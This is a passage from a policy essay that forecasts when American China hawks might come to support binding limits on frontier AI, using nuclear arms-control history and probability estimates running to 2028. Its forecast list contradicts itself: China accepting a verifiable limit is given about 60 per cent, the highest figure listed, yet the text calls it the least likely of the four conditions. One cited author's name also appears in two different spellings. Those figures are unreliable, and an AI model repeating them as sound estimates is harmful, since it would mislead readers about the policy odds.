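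Chinese and Western researchers are working together on verification. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) describe three approaches, based on oversight, proofs and infrastructure, and say that these vary in maturity and need more research and testing. Supporters of this work cite nuclear verification as a precedent, as Amodo does in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. The precedent is fair, but nuclear verification took decades, and there may not be that much time for AI. Reagan proposed the zero option in 1981 and signed the INF Treaty six years later, and the missiles it covered had changed little in between. If a limit on AI models took six years to negotiate, the models it covered would no longer be in use.

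### When more hawks would turn

Amodei reversed his view of a slowdown in under eight months, whereas Kissinger took thirty years after leaving office to endorse abolition. The forecasts below therefore run only to the end of 2028. They concern a wider shift, in which at least ten members of Congress who opposed binding limits on frontier AI because of China come to support such a limit. The probabilities are judgements and don't come from a model.

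- *More briefings, reports and open letters, but no serious accident:* about 15 per cent. The 2022 and 2023 experiments moved few informed people, and hawks such as Weinberger knew the nuclear war plan without turning.
- *A major accident caused by an American company's own system, with no foreign government involved:* about 50 per cent. Sceptics in the 2023 study said demonstrations would move them, and visible failure in Vietnam turned far more leaders than nuclear briefings did. That war lasted years, however, and a single accident may fade.
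- *A major AI attack that Americans blame on China:* about 10 per cent, with tighter export controls much more likely. Reagan drew hawkish conclusions from his frights, and some former officials reacted that way to the hacking models of April 2026.
- *China accepts a limit on its own companies that outsiders can check:* about 60 per cent. This would undercut the reason that Johnson and other hawks give most often, much as Gorbachev undercut the case against dealing with Moscow. It is also the least likely of these four conditions.

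Governments could restrict AI even if few hawks come to favor restraint. In the institute's 2026 survey, the median expert and the median superforecaster both gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict an AI system's first release on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government restricted two Anthropic models, but this didn't count toward the forecast because the models had already been released.

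### When the turns would last

Limits that depend on a president's goodwill will probably not survive the next change of president. If the White House Accord is still voluntary in January 2029, it has perhaps a one in four chance of still working a year later. Trump revoked Biden's order as soon as he could, and his own ban on Anthropic's models lasted 19 days. The nuclear treaties lasted much longer, thirty years for the ABM Treaty and fifteen for New START.

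Support that depends on the American lead should last only as long as the lead does. If respected testers find Chinese models as capable as American ones, there is about an 80 per cent chance that Amodei will stop supporting a slowdown that China doesn't join, because he wants any American slowdown to be no larger than the lead. A verified agreement with China would remove this dependence on the lead.

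Support won through concessions is likely to disappear first. If companies back a speed limit on AI development in exchange for antitrust protection or freedom from state laws, most will probably oppose the next limit unless they get new concessions, as Jackson supported SALT I and then fought SALT II. A better sign of lasting support would be a company or an official that keeps backing the limit after a rival gains from it.
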